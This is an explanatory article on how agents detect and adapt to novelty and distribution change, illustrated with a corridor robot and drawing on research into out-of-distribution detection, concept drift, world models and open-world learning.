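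A later version, the posterior predictive check, fits the model to the data and then tests it against the same data. This makes the check lenient, because fitting has already reduced the discrepancy. Neither version separates outliers from novelty by itself. One pedestrian is enough to make the bell curve fail a check on the slowest crossing of the day, and the robot would still have to see whether the misfit continues.

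Prijatelj and colleagues turn this kind of criticism into a stopping rule. The agent tests its known models one by one and reports novelty once it has rejected them all. A model passes if the observed sequence is typical of it, meaning that the average log-probability per observation is close to the value expected under the model. For a bell curve, the squared deviations from the mean, measured in standard deviations, must average about 1. In the example, they average about 5.8 around a mean of 85 seconds and more around a mean of 60, so the models for both floors fail.

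A sequence can also be *too* probable. If the robot's clock jams and reports exactly 60.0 seconds for every crossing, each reading is the most probable one on the old floor. But the squared deviations average zero, so the sequence as a whole is not typical and the model fails. CUSUM and the outlier tests would not have detected the fault.

A change can still leave the average the same. If crossings of a new floor have a mean of 63 seconds and a standard deviation of 4, their squared deviations from the old model's mean, divided by its variance, average (3² + 4²)/5² = 1, as they would on the old floor. Prijatelj and colleagues also describe comparing the full distribution of the observations with each model. This would reveal the difference, but the robot has to wait until it has enough crossings to estimate a distribution.

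The paper proves that the expected number of observations before the agent rejects every model is finite. The proof assumes a finite list of models, a tolerance chosen in advance and a source that is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics stay the same and can be learned from one long run. The new floor must therefore stay the same while the robot examines it. The paper covers only how the agent discovers that its list is wrong, and leaves learning a new model to later work.

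### What a perfect model of the old data leaves open

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a simpler method, treating any observation with a low probability density under the old distribution as a sign of something new, can fail even when the model of the old data is exactly right. This is because density depends on the units used to record the data.

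Suppose the corridor is 60 metres long, so a crossing of t seconds has an average speed of v = 60/t metres per second. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of speeds as

p(v) = p(t) × |dt/dv| = p(t) × t²/60.

The last factor is large for slow crossings and small for fast ones, so switching from seconds to metres per second can change which crossing looks stranger, even though the log contains the same information. In seconds, a 36-second crossing has 2.7 times the density of an 85-second one, so the slow crossing looks stranger. In metres per second, the slow crossing has 2.1 times the density of the fast one, so the fast crossing looks stranger.

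The robot can remove the differences in density altogether by recording each crossing as a percentile of the old distribution. The old crossings then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has a density of exactly 1. The 85-second crossing becomes 0.9999997, which has the same density as 0.5. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any ranking of observations, some reversible conversion puts their densities in that order. With two or more measurements per observation, a conversion can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the distribution unchanged.

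In a less contrived example, they generate an image in which most pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colour values as the white ones, so black and white have the same density, and a density detector flags only the grey.

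The proofs assume continuous measurements and a density above zero everywhere in the range. The conclusion also rests on the principle that, with unlimited data, the verdict should not depend on which reversible conversion someone has applied. A critic could reject this principle because a designer may have good reasons to work in seconds. Le Lan and Dinh would answer that those reasons are prior knowledge about anomalies, and that the designer should state them.

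Some of the earlier calculations don't have this problem. The chance of a crossing *at least as slow* as 85 seconds is one in 3.5 million in any units, because the designer has already decided that slow crossings are suspicious. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem too, since the conversion factor cancels. But a ratio needs a second distribution, which is an explicit guess about how outliers or new floors behave. For changes that nobody has imagined, that distribution is the likelihood that the catch-all lacks.

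Li and colleagues make the point with two bell curves, which can be applied to the corridor. Suppose crossings on the new floor have a mean of 70 seconds and the old standard deviation. If the robot ranks crossings by their density under the true old distribution, a random new crossing looks more suspicious than a random old one 86 percent of the time. If it uses an absurd model in which old crossings averaged far below zero seconds, the figure rises to 92 percent. The absurd model does better because it happens to match the direction of the change, ranking every slower crossing as more suspicious, while the true one also gives high ranks to unusually fast crossings. If crossings on the new floor had instead been 10 seconds faster than on the old one, the absurd model would have ranked the new crossing as more suspicious only 8 percent of the time.

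### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when any algorithm could learn to recognise new kinds of data after training only on familiar ones. At test time, the algorithm receives a mixture of the two in unknown proportions and must label each item. Detection counts as learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, gets close to the lowest error rate possible for its type of rule, for every pair of familiar and new distributions in a permitted set.

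They prove that this is impossible for any set of rules worth using if every pair of distributions is allowed. The main obstacle is overlap between the distributions. A crossing of 66 seconds is equally probable on an old floor with a mean of 60 and a new one with a mean of 72, so the best label depends on how common crossings of the new floor are, and a log from the old floor contains no information about that.

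Even when overlap is forbidden, detection remains unlearnable if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility), includes a rule that flags any given point, and includes rules that accept infinitely many points as familiar. Most neural networks of fixed size have a finite VC dimension. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves a conjecture from the earlier work by extending the result to unrestricted sets of rules, and to a weaker standard in which some distributions may need far more data than others. The difficulty is that any log is finite. If it contains crossings of 58.1 and 58.3 seconds but none of 58.2, the assumptions don't exclude a new floor on which every crossing takes 58.2 seconds.

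Further assumptions make detection possible. If new data always lie at least a known distance from familiar data, say 5 seconds, the robot can accept everything within 5 seconds of a logged crossing and flag the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this works with enough data. They prove similar results when familiar and new data do not overlap and either distribution has a suitably smooth density. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when there are only finitely many possible inputs and the rules are flexible enough. They also find that it is learnable when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and one rule can be nearly optimal for the familiar data and for every permitted kind of new data. They conclude that people should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

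Crossing times violate the no-overlap condition because bell curves never reach zero, so any two of them overlap. But these theorems are about sorting individual items from a mixture. After the workers leave, every crossing is on the new floor, and the robot can pool any number of them. Two overlapping distributions with different means are easy to tell apart after a hundred crossings, so the impossibility results don't undermine the change detectors of the previous section, though they do apply to a robot that has to decide from a single crossing.

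### Detectors built on classifiers

Many practical detectors start with a network trained to sort images into known classes. Some flag an image when the network's classification is uncertain, and others when the network's internal features for the image are far from those of the training images. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity measures whether the image comes from a new distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used feature distance to detect dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so a dog scored as more unusual than a familiar image only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

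Using a network's uncertainty about an image's class to detect unfamiliar images worked little better. The team tested 14 networks trained on a large set of photographs, with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the uncertainty methods also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images. The networks also often gave high uncertainty to familiar photographs that showed several objects.

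Bayesian methods, which measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, became worse at detection as the training set grew. Similarly, after a thousand corridor crossings the robot can estimate the old mean crossing time to within a fraction of a second, but that precision is no evidence that the floor hasn't changed.

The team also tried an "anything else" class, a practical version of a catch-all. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on those examples gave the catch-all a likelihood that was wrong for most of the things it was supposed to cover.

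Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, makes a similar argument in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024). He argues that image networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because the wings activate nothing it uses to recognise elephants. It might treat an ordinary elephant half hidden by a tree as new. Dietterich's group had met the practical problem years earlier with a classifier for freshwater insects. The classifier was about 90 percent accurate on the 54 kinds it knew, but rivers worldwide contain some 76,000 species, as well as leaves and rubbish. In 2011 the group estimated an error rate of 20 percent in telling new kinds from known ones, which made the classifier unusable in the field.

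Both Dietterich and Li and colleagues report that broader training helps, because a network trained on more varied data has more features with which to represent something new. Yet even the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, trained on images from across the internet, gave some new images features that no detector could have distinguished from those of familiar images. The delivery robot has a much simpler version of this limitation. It logs only crossing times, so its data would not reveal a floor that wore out its wheels without slowing it down.

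### Adding the missing hypothesis

An agent that finds its list of hypotheses is wrong still needs a new hypothesis and a probability for it. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. John Earman discussed one solution in 1992, in which each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all and the older theories keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes a separate possible cause of patients' symptoms instead of part of "something else". Each new theory has to take its probability from a smaller remainder than the last, and Earman doubted that this could describe a scientific revolution.

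Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking remainder by never assigning the catch-all a probability. All stated probabilities are then conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. When the agent adds a hypothesis, the old ones keep their probabilities relative to one another, and the agent applies the old evidence to the new one. If the inspector adds the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, with the same prior as each of the two kinds of kitchen, five positive tests raise its probability to 99.97 percent. With a prior of only one in a thousand, it still reaches 86 percent. The careless kitchen remains over three million times as probable as the careful one.

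One weakness is that the inspector invented the hypothesis to explain the same results that now support it. Anyone can devise a hypothesis that makes past data certain, so only the prior can keep out bad ones, and no rule fixes the prior. The inspector could test the hypothesis directly by dipping a strip in clean water. Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave open when an agent should start looking for a new hypothesis, although they mention that agents typically do so because the evidence is very improbable under every listed hypothesis.

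The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a similar rule from a theory of choice in 2013. When their agent becomes aware of new actions or outcomes, the set of possible states of the world grows. If the agent's preferences among the old options stay consistent, each old state loses the same fraction of its probability to the new ones, so the ratios between old states don't change. They call this reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary Bayesian updating also preserves the ratios between the remaining states, but it eliminates states instead of adding them.

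Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue that the rule doesn't hold in general, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner entering his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning his surprise party. The suggestion makes an affair less probable relative to innocent friendship, although he had already considered both.

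The cleaning machine has this effect in the corridor. Two slow crossings of similar length raised the odds of a changed floor to 110 to 1. If the engineer then learns that a cleaning machine caused most of the past delays, and that it often delays two crossings in a row, the odds fall to 1 to 5. "The floor has changed" and "the floor has not changed" were both on the list beforehand, yet the ratio of their probabilities has shifted by a factor of several hundred. A defender of the rule could reply that it applies only to finer descriptions, such as a new floor and two separate pedestrians, whose ratio need not change. But the agent would then have to know which of its old descriptions are fine enough, and it can't be sure of that until it becomes aware of the new possibility.

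### Anomalies in science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described how scientists respond when a measurement conflicts with an accepted theory. They usually blame the instrument or the calculation, or put the problem aside. They begin to doubt the theory only when such anomalies accumulate or resist the best efforts to remove them. Like the agent, these scientists must choose between discarding an observation and revising a model, often with no adequate model on their list. Kuhn's anomalies differ from novelties in the sense used here, because nature has usually not changed and the theory was wrong all along.

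Kuhn illustrated the early stage with an experiment that the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published in 1949. They showed playing cards briefly to 28 students and lengthened the exposure until each student named the card correctly. Some were trick cards with the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but after one second they had still failed on about 10 percent of the trick cards.

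Students usually made their errors confidently, reporting a black four of hearts, for example, as an ordinary four of spades or hearts. Others reported compromises, such as a purplish colour, and some became so confused that they were no longer sure what a spade looked like. After one or two trick cards, students generally recognised later ones much sooner. In effect, they had been choosing the best match from a list of 52 cards, and then added a new kind of card to the list. The experiment tested perception over fractions of a second, and Kuhn extended it to decades of research only by analogy.

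Kuhn also held that scientists never completely abandon a theory until they have a rival to replace it. Salmon agrees, at least for mature sciences, and sees this as a reason to be content with ratios between theories. If they are right, a check like Box's can make scientists uneasy but won't by itself make them give up the theory. A designer needn't build a robot to behave the same way. A robot that has rejected both its dry-floor and wet-floor models, and has no third, can still stop relying on its arrival times and call an engineer.

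Patience with anomalies is often justified. For about sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. Astronomers kept the theory, and around 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, proposed that another unseen planet was the cause. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never confirmed it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

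## Designing an agent that can revise its model

A robot that has rejected both of its floor models can call an engineer, but a vehicle on the sea bed may have to continue without help. Langley had such machines in mind when he described the problem of open-world learning. An agent starts with expertise that works well in some range of environments. Then sudden, unannounced changes to the environment make it perform worse. The agent must use its limited experience of the altered environment to work out when the changes occurred and how to revise its expertise to perform acceptably again.

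### The corridor robot in four parts

Langley suggests that such an agent needs four components. In the corridor example, the performance element plans routes and drives the robot, and chooses the 60-second corridor over the 70-second detour. The monitoring element compares each crossing time with the estimate and reports the 85-second crossing as an anomaly. It also monitors the robot's own behaviour, so it would detect if the robot kept veering to the right. The diagnostic element looks for the faulty part of the robot's expertise, proposes causes and chooses among them. The repair element then corrects that part.

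As with the faulty clock earlier, diagnosis often needs evidence from elsewhere. Suppose the crossings stay slow, and the robot also uses a shorter corridor that normally takes 30 seconds:

| Cause | Long corridor | Short corridor |
|---|---|---|
| New floor in the long corridor | 85 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Worn wheels | 85 seconds | 42.5 seconds |
| Faulty clock | 85 seconds | 55 seconds |

Worn wheels slow every crossing by the same proportion, while the faulty clock always adds 25 seconds. The robot could probably tell the three causes apart by making one trip through the short corridor, and a time of 75 seconds would suggest that the true cause is missing from the table. A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than no diagnosis. If the robot attributes a delay caused by a new floor to worn wheels, it will raise its estimates for every corridor in the building by 42 percent, and nearly all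 of them will be wrong.

*A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) describes a working agent of this general kind. Its task was to gather materials and make a pogo stick in Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft. The agent stores its knowledge as logical statements, predicts the result of each action and compares the prediction with what it senses afterwards. In one test, a fence appeared around the table where the agent had to work. The agent had never encountered a fence, but it assumed that it could break any material not marked as unbreakable, so it made a new plan and broke through. With the fence, the task took 90.4 steps on average, compared with 87.7 without it.

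An independent team then devised 180 scenarios without telling the designers what they were. The agent never reported a novelty that wasn't there, but it missed some real ones. For example, it didn't notice when the outer walls changed to a different material, because it made no predictions about the walls. A monitoring element can only detect violations of predictions that the agent makes.

### Repair instead of retraining

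Langley argues that skipping diagnosis and having the agent relearn everything after each change would be unacceptably slow. Usually only some aspects of the environment change, and an agent's expertise consists of separate parts, so most of it is still correct. Changes may also come repeatedly, and the agent would have to start again each time. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, can need millions of runs, which is impractical for a physical machine without a simulator of its new surroundings.

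In a building with 40 corridors, the robot needs to cross each one about 25 times to estimate its mean crossing time to within a second or so. Relearning the whole building takes 1,000 crossings, while repairing the estimate for one corridor takes 25. A robot that repairs only that estimate is assuming that the other 39 corridors haven't changed.

Langley (2022) argues in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* that any learner needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that restrict which models it considers. Stronger assumptions usually let it learn from fewer examples. Existing expertise provides such a bias, but it is reliable only if the environment changes piecemeal. He says some researchers have taken "open-world" to mean that the problem must be entirely unconstrained, which he considers unrealistic. He would build in general assumptions about physical environments, such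 as that they contain objects, places and natural processes, without specifying which ones.

A novelty may break the assumption that makes repair fast. If workers resurface all 40 corridors in one night, a robot that repairs each estimate separately needs the full 1,000 crossings. A robot that assumes a new surface slows every corridor by the same proportion could repair all 40 estimates after 25 crossings, but if the workers had resurfaced only one corridor, it would wrongly change its estimates for the other 39. No design is fast for every change, so the designer has to decide which kinds to prepare for.

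### What to do while the cause is unclear

The robot can quarantine the slow crossing while it diagnoses the cause, rather than delete it or average it into the old estimate. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) describes a "novelty manager" that sends each unfamiliar item either to an ignore set or to a buffer. Another component groups similar items from the buffer. The manager then checks the quality of each group and accepts it as a discovery, returns it to the buffer or ignores it. OLINDDA, a 2007 algorithm summarised in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), similarly clusters its stored unknowns at intervals, then merges each cluster with a known one or adds it as new. In the corridor, quarantined times of 85, 84 and 87 seconds would form a group, but 85, 140 and 110 would not.

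Quarantine also gives the robot data it can use to revise its model as soon as it confirms a change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes EDDM, a detector that tracks the spacing between a classifier's errors. When a measure of this spacing falls below 95 percent of its best value, EDDM starts storing data. If the measure falls below 90 percent, EDDM reports a change, and the classifier can retrain at once on the stored data. Crossing times take little memory to store, but video takes more. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) lists memory use among the drawbacks of methods that buffer complete observations.

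The robot can also keep two estimates, a slow one from its whole log and a fast one from the last five crossings. One 85-second crossing moves the fast estimate to about 65 seconds and leaves the slow one near 60. If a pedestrian caused the delay, the slow estimate will usually be closer to the next crossing time, although the fast one will be closer by chance about three times in ten. If the floor is new, the fast estimate will be closer nearly every time. *LUNAR* (2020) uses a scheme of this type, which Bach and Maloof proposed in 2008. It tracks how often the fast learner is right and the slow one wrong, and replaces the slow learner when that share passes a threshold.

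*DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi et al., 2020) combines this idea with a change detector. When the detector raises an alarm, the algorithm starts a new model beside the old one. For a fixed period it predicts with whichever did better on the latest batch of data, then keeps the model with the better record. The detector can be very sensitive because a false alarm no longer makes the algorithm discard a model that took a long time to train.

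Repeating the action is often the quickest way to find out more. The robot can cross the corridor again, whereas an analyst with a finished log can't. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the floor has changed, and crossing a changed floor takes 85 seconds. Another crossing then takes 72.5 seconds on average, only 2.5 more than the detour. If the robot finds that the floor is unchanged, it saves 10 seconds on every later trip. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure of a change should test the corridor once if it expects to make more than about 150 further trips.

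A repeated crossing is a good test only if the cause of the first delay has had time to go away. A robot that turns round immediately may meet the same pedestrian or cleaning machine, so it should wait ten minutes first.

Until it knows the cause, the robot should also prefer actions it can reverse. Muhammad and colleagues designed their agent so that it can try out a change to its knowledge during a single task and keep it for later tasks only after verifying it. In the corridor, driving slowly or taking the detour once is easy to reverse. Telling every robot in the building to take the detour is riskier, because a mistake could go uncorrected unless one of them still crosses the corridor occasionally.

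### Setting the threshold by cost

How sure the robot should be before it acts depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose it carries blood samples, and a slippery floor could tip it over. If the floor has changed and the robot carries on as before, the expected damage is $500. If the floor hasn't changed and the robot takes precautions, it wastes $5 of time. When the probability of a change is p, precautions are the cheaper choice if

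p × 500 > (1 − p) × 5,

which means p > 5/505, or about 1 percent. If only time is at stake, missing the change costs 15 seconds a trip and a false alarm costs 10, so the threshold is 10/25, or 40 percent.

The same evidence can therefore justify opposite decisions. Assuming, as before, one outlier per 100 crossings and one change per 1,000, a single 85-second crossing makes the probability of a change 9 percent. At that probability, the robot with the blood samples should take precautions, and the one that can only lose time should carry on. A slower crossing wouldn't raise the probability, so the second robot should always wait for another slow crossing similar to the first before reacting. The robot with the samples should react to any single crossing longer than about 76 seconds. It will raise about two false alarms every three days, mostly because of pedestrians, but at $5 each they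 are worth it.

The usefulness of this threshold depends on how accurately the robot estimates the probability of a change. If changes are ten times rarer than the designer thinks, an 85-second crossing makes that probability 1 percent instead of 9, and the two choices cost about the same. A test would make the decision depend less on the designer's estimate. The robot could leave the samples behind and cross again empty, at a cost of perhaps $1. If the second crossing took 84 seconds, the probability of a change would be far above the threshold, and if it took 61 seconds, the probability would be far below it.

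How long an agent should keep adapting also depends on the risks of continuing and of stopping. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, contrast a four-legged inspection robot with a rover stuck on another planet. If the robot damages a joint, it may only need to learn to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, because further experiments could damage the factory around it. The rover has to keep adapting, even at the risk of more damage.

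### A detector without a tuned threshold

Choosing a threshold in advance requires some idea of how large the changes will be, which a designer lacks in an open world. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid the choice by using a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what an agent will observe next. At each step, the network has a summary h of what has happened so far and receives an image x. From these it infers z, a compact description of the present situation. It can estimate z from h and x together, from either alone, or from neither. To leave out the history, the detector replaces h with an empty summary, h₀.

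The detector compares these estimates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) × log(P(z) / Q(z)),

which is zero when P and Q are the same and large when Q gives little probability to what P considers likely. An observation counts as normal if

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

The left side is the surprise, or how far the image shifts a prediction made from the history. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on a blind guess. In a familiar environment, the history predicts well and the image is easy to interpret, so the left side is small and the right side is large. A novelty tends to raise the left side and lower the right.

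Suppose the corridor robot's world model sorts images into 1,000 kinds of scene, all equally probable before it has any information. Given both history and image, it is practically certain of one of them. With made-up probabilities for that scene, the two sides are as follows:

| Camera image | Probability from history alone | Probability from image alone | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
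| Empty corridor | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Pedestrian | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Unfamiliar floor | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 2.3 |

The left side is the logarithm of 1 divided by the first probability, and the right side is the logarithm of the second probability divided by 1/1,000. The pedestrian is surprising but easy to recognise, so the detector accepts the image. It flags the floor, which is both surprising and hard to recognise. If the image alone made the scene less probable than a blind guess, the right side would be negative. The detector would then flag the image whatever the history predicted, because the left side is a divergence and can't be less than zero.

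The detector separates what the model can interpret from what it can't, so a stray event could set it off as well as a lasting change. A ceiling tile that falls in front of the robot could do so, even if a cleaner removes it a minute later. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured false positives in the unchanged training environments and didn't add stray events. A robot that uses the detector would still need to look at later crossings to tell whether a change has lasted.

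They tested the new detector on video games, a grid world and simulated robots, and compared it with RIQN. RIQN is an earlier method that feeds the prediction errors of several networks into CUSUM and needs tuning. The new detector's false positive rate was at most 1 percent in every environment, while RIQN's averaged 31 percent in the Atari games and 28 percent in the robot simulations. When the cars in the game Freeway became invisible, the new detector detected the change immediately. In a boxing game, it took 53 steps on average to detect a one-armed boxer, while RIQN took 348.

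RIQN did less well on some changes to the simulated robots' physics. When the experimenters changed the damping in a four-legged robot, RIQN's scores separated new observations from old ones barely better than chance. It was much faster at detecting changes in a pole-balancing task, but with a false positive rate of up to 68 percent.

Another weakness is that the detector can flag unchanged parts of the environment that the agent didn't see in training. In a grid world where the experimenters had disabled the goal, the detector was right only 49 percent of the time because it flagged the view through a door from the far side, which the trained agent had never had a reason to look at. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised the accuracy to 91 percent.

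### From detection to recovery

Zollicoffer and colleagues leave the response to others. Domberg and Schildbach's robots retrain themselves when the world model's predictions go wrong. Their system predicts 15 steps ahead and starts retraining when the average error in observations or rewards is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. It trains only on data from after the alarm and stops when several measures have stabilized. A model car that had learned to drive in simulation adapted to a real track this way. It drove erratically and crashed at first, became steadier after about eight minutes, and took some 40,000 steps to reach the rewards it had earned in simulation. Then the experimenters put socks on its rear wheels, and within about 10,000 steps it had learned to drive a little more slowly. The crashes are a serious limitation, since a learner of this type has to make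 a mistake several times before it stops making it. The alarm is also so simple that a single bad reading could start retraining.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applies CUSUM to the world model's error instead, so that only sustained errors count. In three simulated runs with a walking robot, the method detected a doubling of gravity 200 to 1,000 frames after it happened, with no false alarms. Yang then compared ways of recovering, in effect a small test of Langley's argument against relearning. A robot that kept its learned model but discarded old data earned an average reward of 323 over the first 30,000 frames after the change. One that started a fresh model earned 171, because it had to learn to predict its own movements again, although it caught up later. A robot that kept training on all its old data earned 268 at first and never recovered.

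When gravity rose by only half, discarding old data was a mistake. The robot that kept everything returned to a reward of about 900, while the one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a simple formula. If M is the size of the change, σ the scatter, and n_old and n_new the numbers of old and new observations, the best weight for the old average is

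(σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new).

With a thousand old crossings and ten new ones, the old average should get a weight of 0.4 percent if the new floor adds 25 seconds to a crossing, but 38 percent if it adds only 2. After a small change, the old data are slightly wrong, but there are enough of them to still improve the estimate.

It also matters whether the old conditions will return. Yang and colleagues compared training on the full history with training on only the newest 10,000 observations, again with a simulated walker:

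| Change | Reward with full history | Reward with recent data only |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| Motors alternating between half and full strength | 481 | 290 |
| None | 936 | 735 |

The last row gives a rough idea of how much harm a false alarm does to a robot that reacts by forgetting. An agent can also respond badly to a change it has detected correctly. In five runs with a permanent change, a detector based on the motors' responses found the change one episode after it happened every time, but a rule for deciding whether to discard old data chose correctly in only three runs.

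Novelty detection can also help an agent that doesn't retrain. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) uses it to limit the effect of an imperfect world model on a robot's plans and reports benefits in simulated manipulation tasks.

### Adapting or simply being robust

Some agents don't need to detect a change or repair their model, because their behaviour doesn't depend on what changed. A timetable that allows 90 seconds for every crossing will usually work on both the old floor and the new one. But it wastes 30 seconds a crossing on the old floor, or 50 minutes a day, and still fails if a crossing takes two minutes.

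Robust agents of this sort appeared in SAIL-ON, a programme on open-world novelty that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. Reviewing its lessons, Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance after a novelty did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. For example, when a familiar object's properties changed, Muhammad and colleagues' agent detected only about two-thirds of the novelties but still completed 76 to 85 percent of its tasks on average, because many of the changes it missed did not interfere with its work.

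Detection is still useful, because a robot that never notices a slippery floor can still lose its samples. But effort spent on detection is not available for coping. Holder and colleagues also stress that agents that act can look for information themselves, while a system that only classifies images has to ask for feedback, such as the correct labels.

Teams in the programme also built ways for agents to characterise novelties, but this did not significantly improve adaptation. This may be because the programme's categories were broad, such as "objects", "interactions" and "environment". A robot that knows only that the environment has changed can't tell which estimate to correct. It also needs to know whether the floor is new or its wheels are worn. The result is therefore better evidence against labelling novelties than against finding their causes, which is the purpose of Langley's diagnostic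 element.

Kejriwal and colleagues measured robustness by changing the rules of games for players that could not adapt. They tested 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate, under 20 changes to the payoffs, and ten simple poker players under five changes to the rules. The average scores of 27 of the 30 strategies changed significantly, at the 99 percent level. Players that always cooperated or always defected had scores ranging from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the new payoffs. The scores of Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, varied much less.

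Tit-for-Tat is probably this steady because it copies its opponent's moves. Over a long match, the two make nearly the same moves, so they earn nearly the same total whatever the payoffs are. But copying also prevents Tit-for-Tat from taking advantage of a change that would reward a different strategy.

In poker, the player that chose its actions at random had the highest average score across the rule changes. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest this is because new rules can't easily disrupt a strategy without a pattern. But the random player already did well under the normal rules, and ended up with 76 percent of the money against one of the more elaborate players. Its success may therefore be due as much to weak opponents as to robustness.

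Robustness may not be enough in the long run. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, and argue that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", meaning that, like the immune system, it gets better at handling adverse events as it meets more of them. The corridor robot could use each resurfacing to learn how often floors change and by how much. Its designer could only guess at both numbers, and better estimates would let the robot recognise the next new floor sooner.

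## Testing whether an agent handles novelty

A tester has to produce a change that the agent's designer did not foresee, then judge how well the agent copes. Both steps depend on how novelty is defined, and there are two main definitions. Langley defines novelty by describing an environment and then altering the description. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, by Terrance Boult and colleagues, defines it by comparing the present state of the world with everything the agent has met before.

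### Altering the world or comparing it with the past

Langley divides an environment into four parts: a setting in space and time, with properties that vary from place to place, such as the traction of a road; the structures in that setting (objects and other agents); the processes that change those structures; and the constraints on what can happen. A novelty is a change to any of these parts. A new corridor floor would change the setting by altering its traction, a new type of trolley would change the structures, a door that closes faster would change a process, and a rule that robots must give way to people would change the constraints. With a suitable simulator, a tester can produce as many such changes as the test needs by writing them into a configuration file.

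Boult and colleagues object that a defined set of worlds, together with a list of transformations between them, is itself a closed world, so a theory that generates novelties this way must be incomplete. They prefer a definition that can be used to recognise novelties without generating them, much as the equation x² + y² = 1 can be used to test whether a point lies on a circle without giving a method for drawing it.

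Their definition rests on a dissimilarity function D, which measures how much two states of the world differ in ways that matter to the task. A state w is a *world novelty* if it differs by more than a threshold δ from every state the agent has experienced:

min D(w, w′) > δ, taking the minimum over all past states w′.

An *observation novelty* passes the same test when D compares only what the sensors deliver. An *agent novelty* is a state that the agent itself classifies as novel. The three can come apart:

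- An imperceptible novelty changes the world but not the observations. A floor that wore out the robot's wheels without slowing it down would be one.
- A faux novelty produces new observations, or a verdict of "novel", in a world that has not changed. The faulty clock is an example.

Boult and colleagues also use regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. A tester can calculate regret from the whole state of the world or from the observations alone, and if the two results differ significantly, the change is a nuisance novelty. The floor that wears out wheels is one of these too. If the tester counts the wear, the detour is the better route, so the robot's regret for taking the corridor is high. Judged by crossing times alone, the corridor is still better and the regret is zero. The tester can't fairly say whether the robot made a mistake,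 which is why Boult and colleagues want evaluations to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in the scoring.

### Gravity changes and the pole stays up

They tried these definitions on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it from falling. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not gravity, the pole's length or the strength of its own push.

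Boult and colleagues measure the dissimilarity of two CartPole worlds by starting both from the same observed state, applying the same push and comparing the resulting states. The average squared difference is the expected prediction error of an agent that is optimal in the first world but acts in the second. Two states of the same world have a dissimilarity of zero, so an unusual starting angle does not count as novel.

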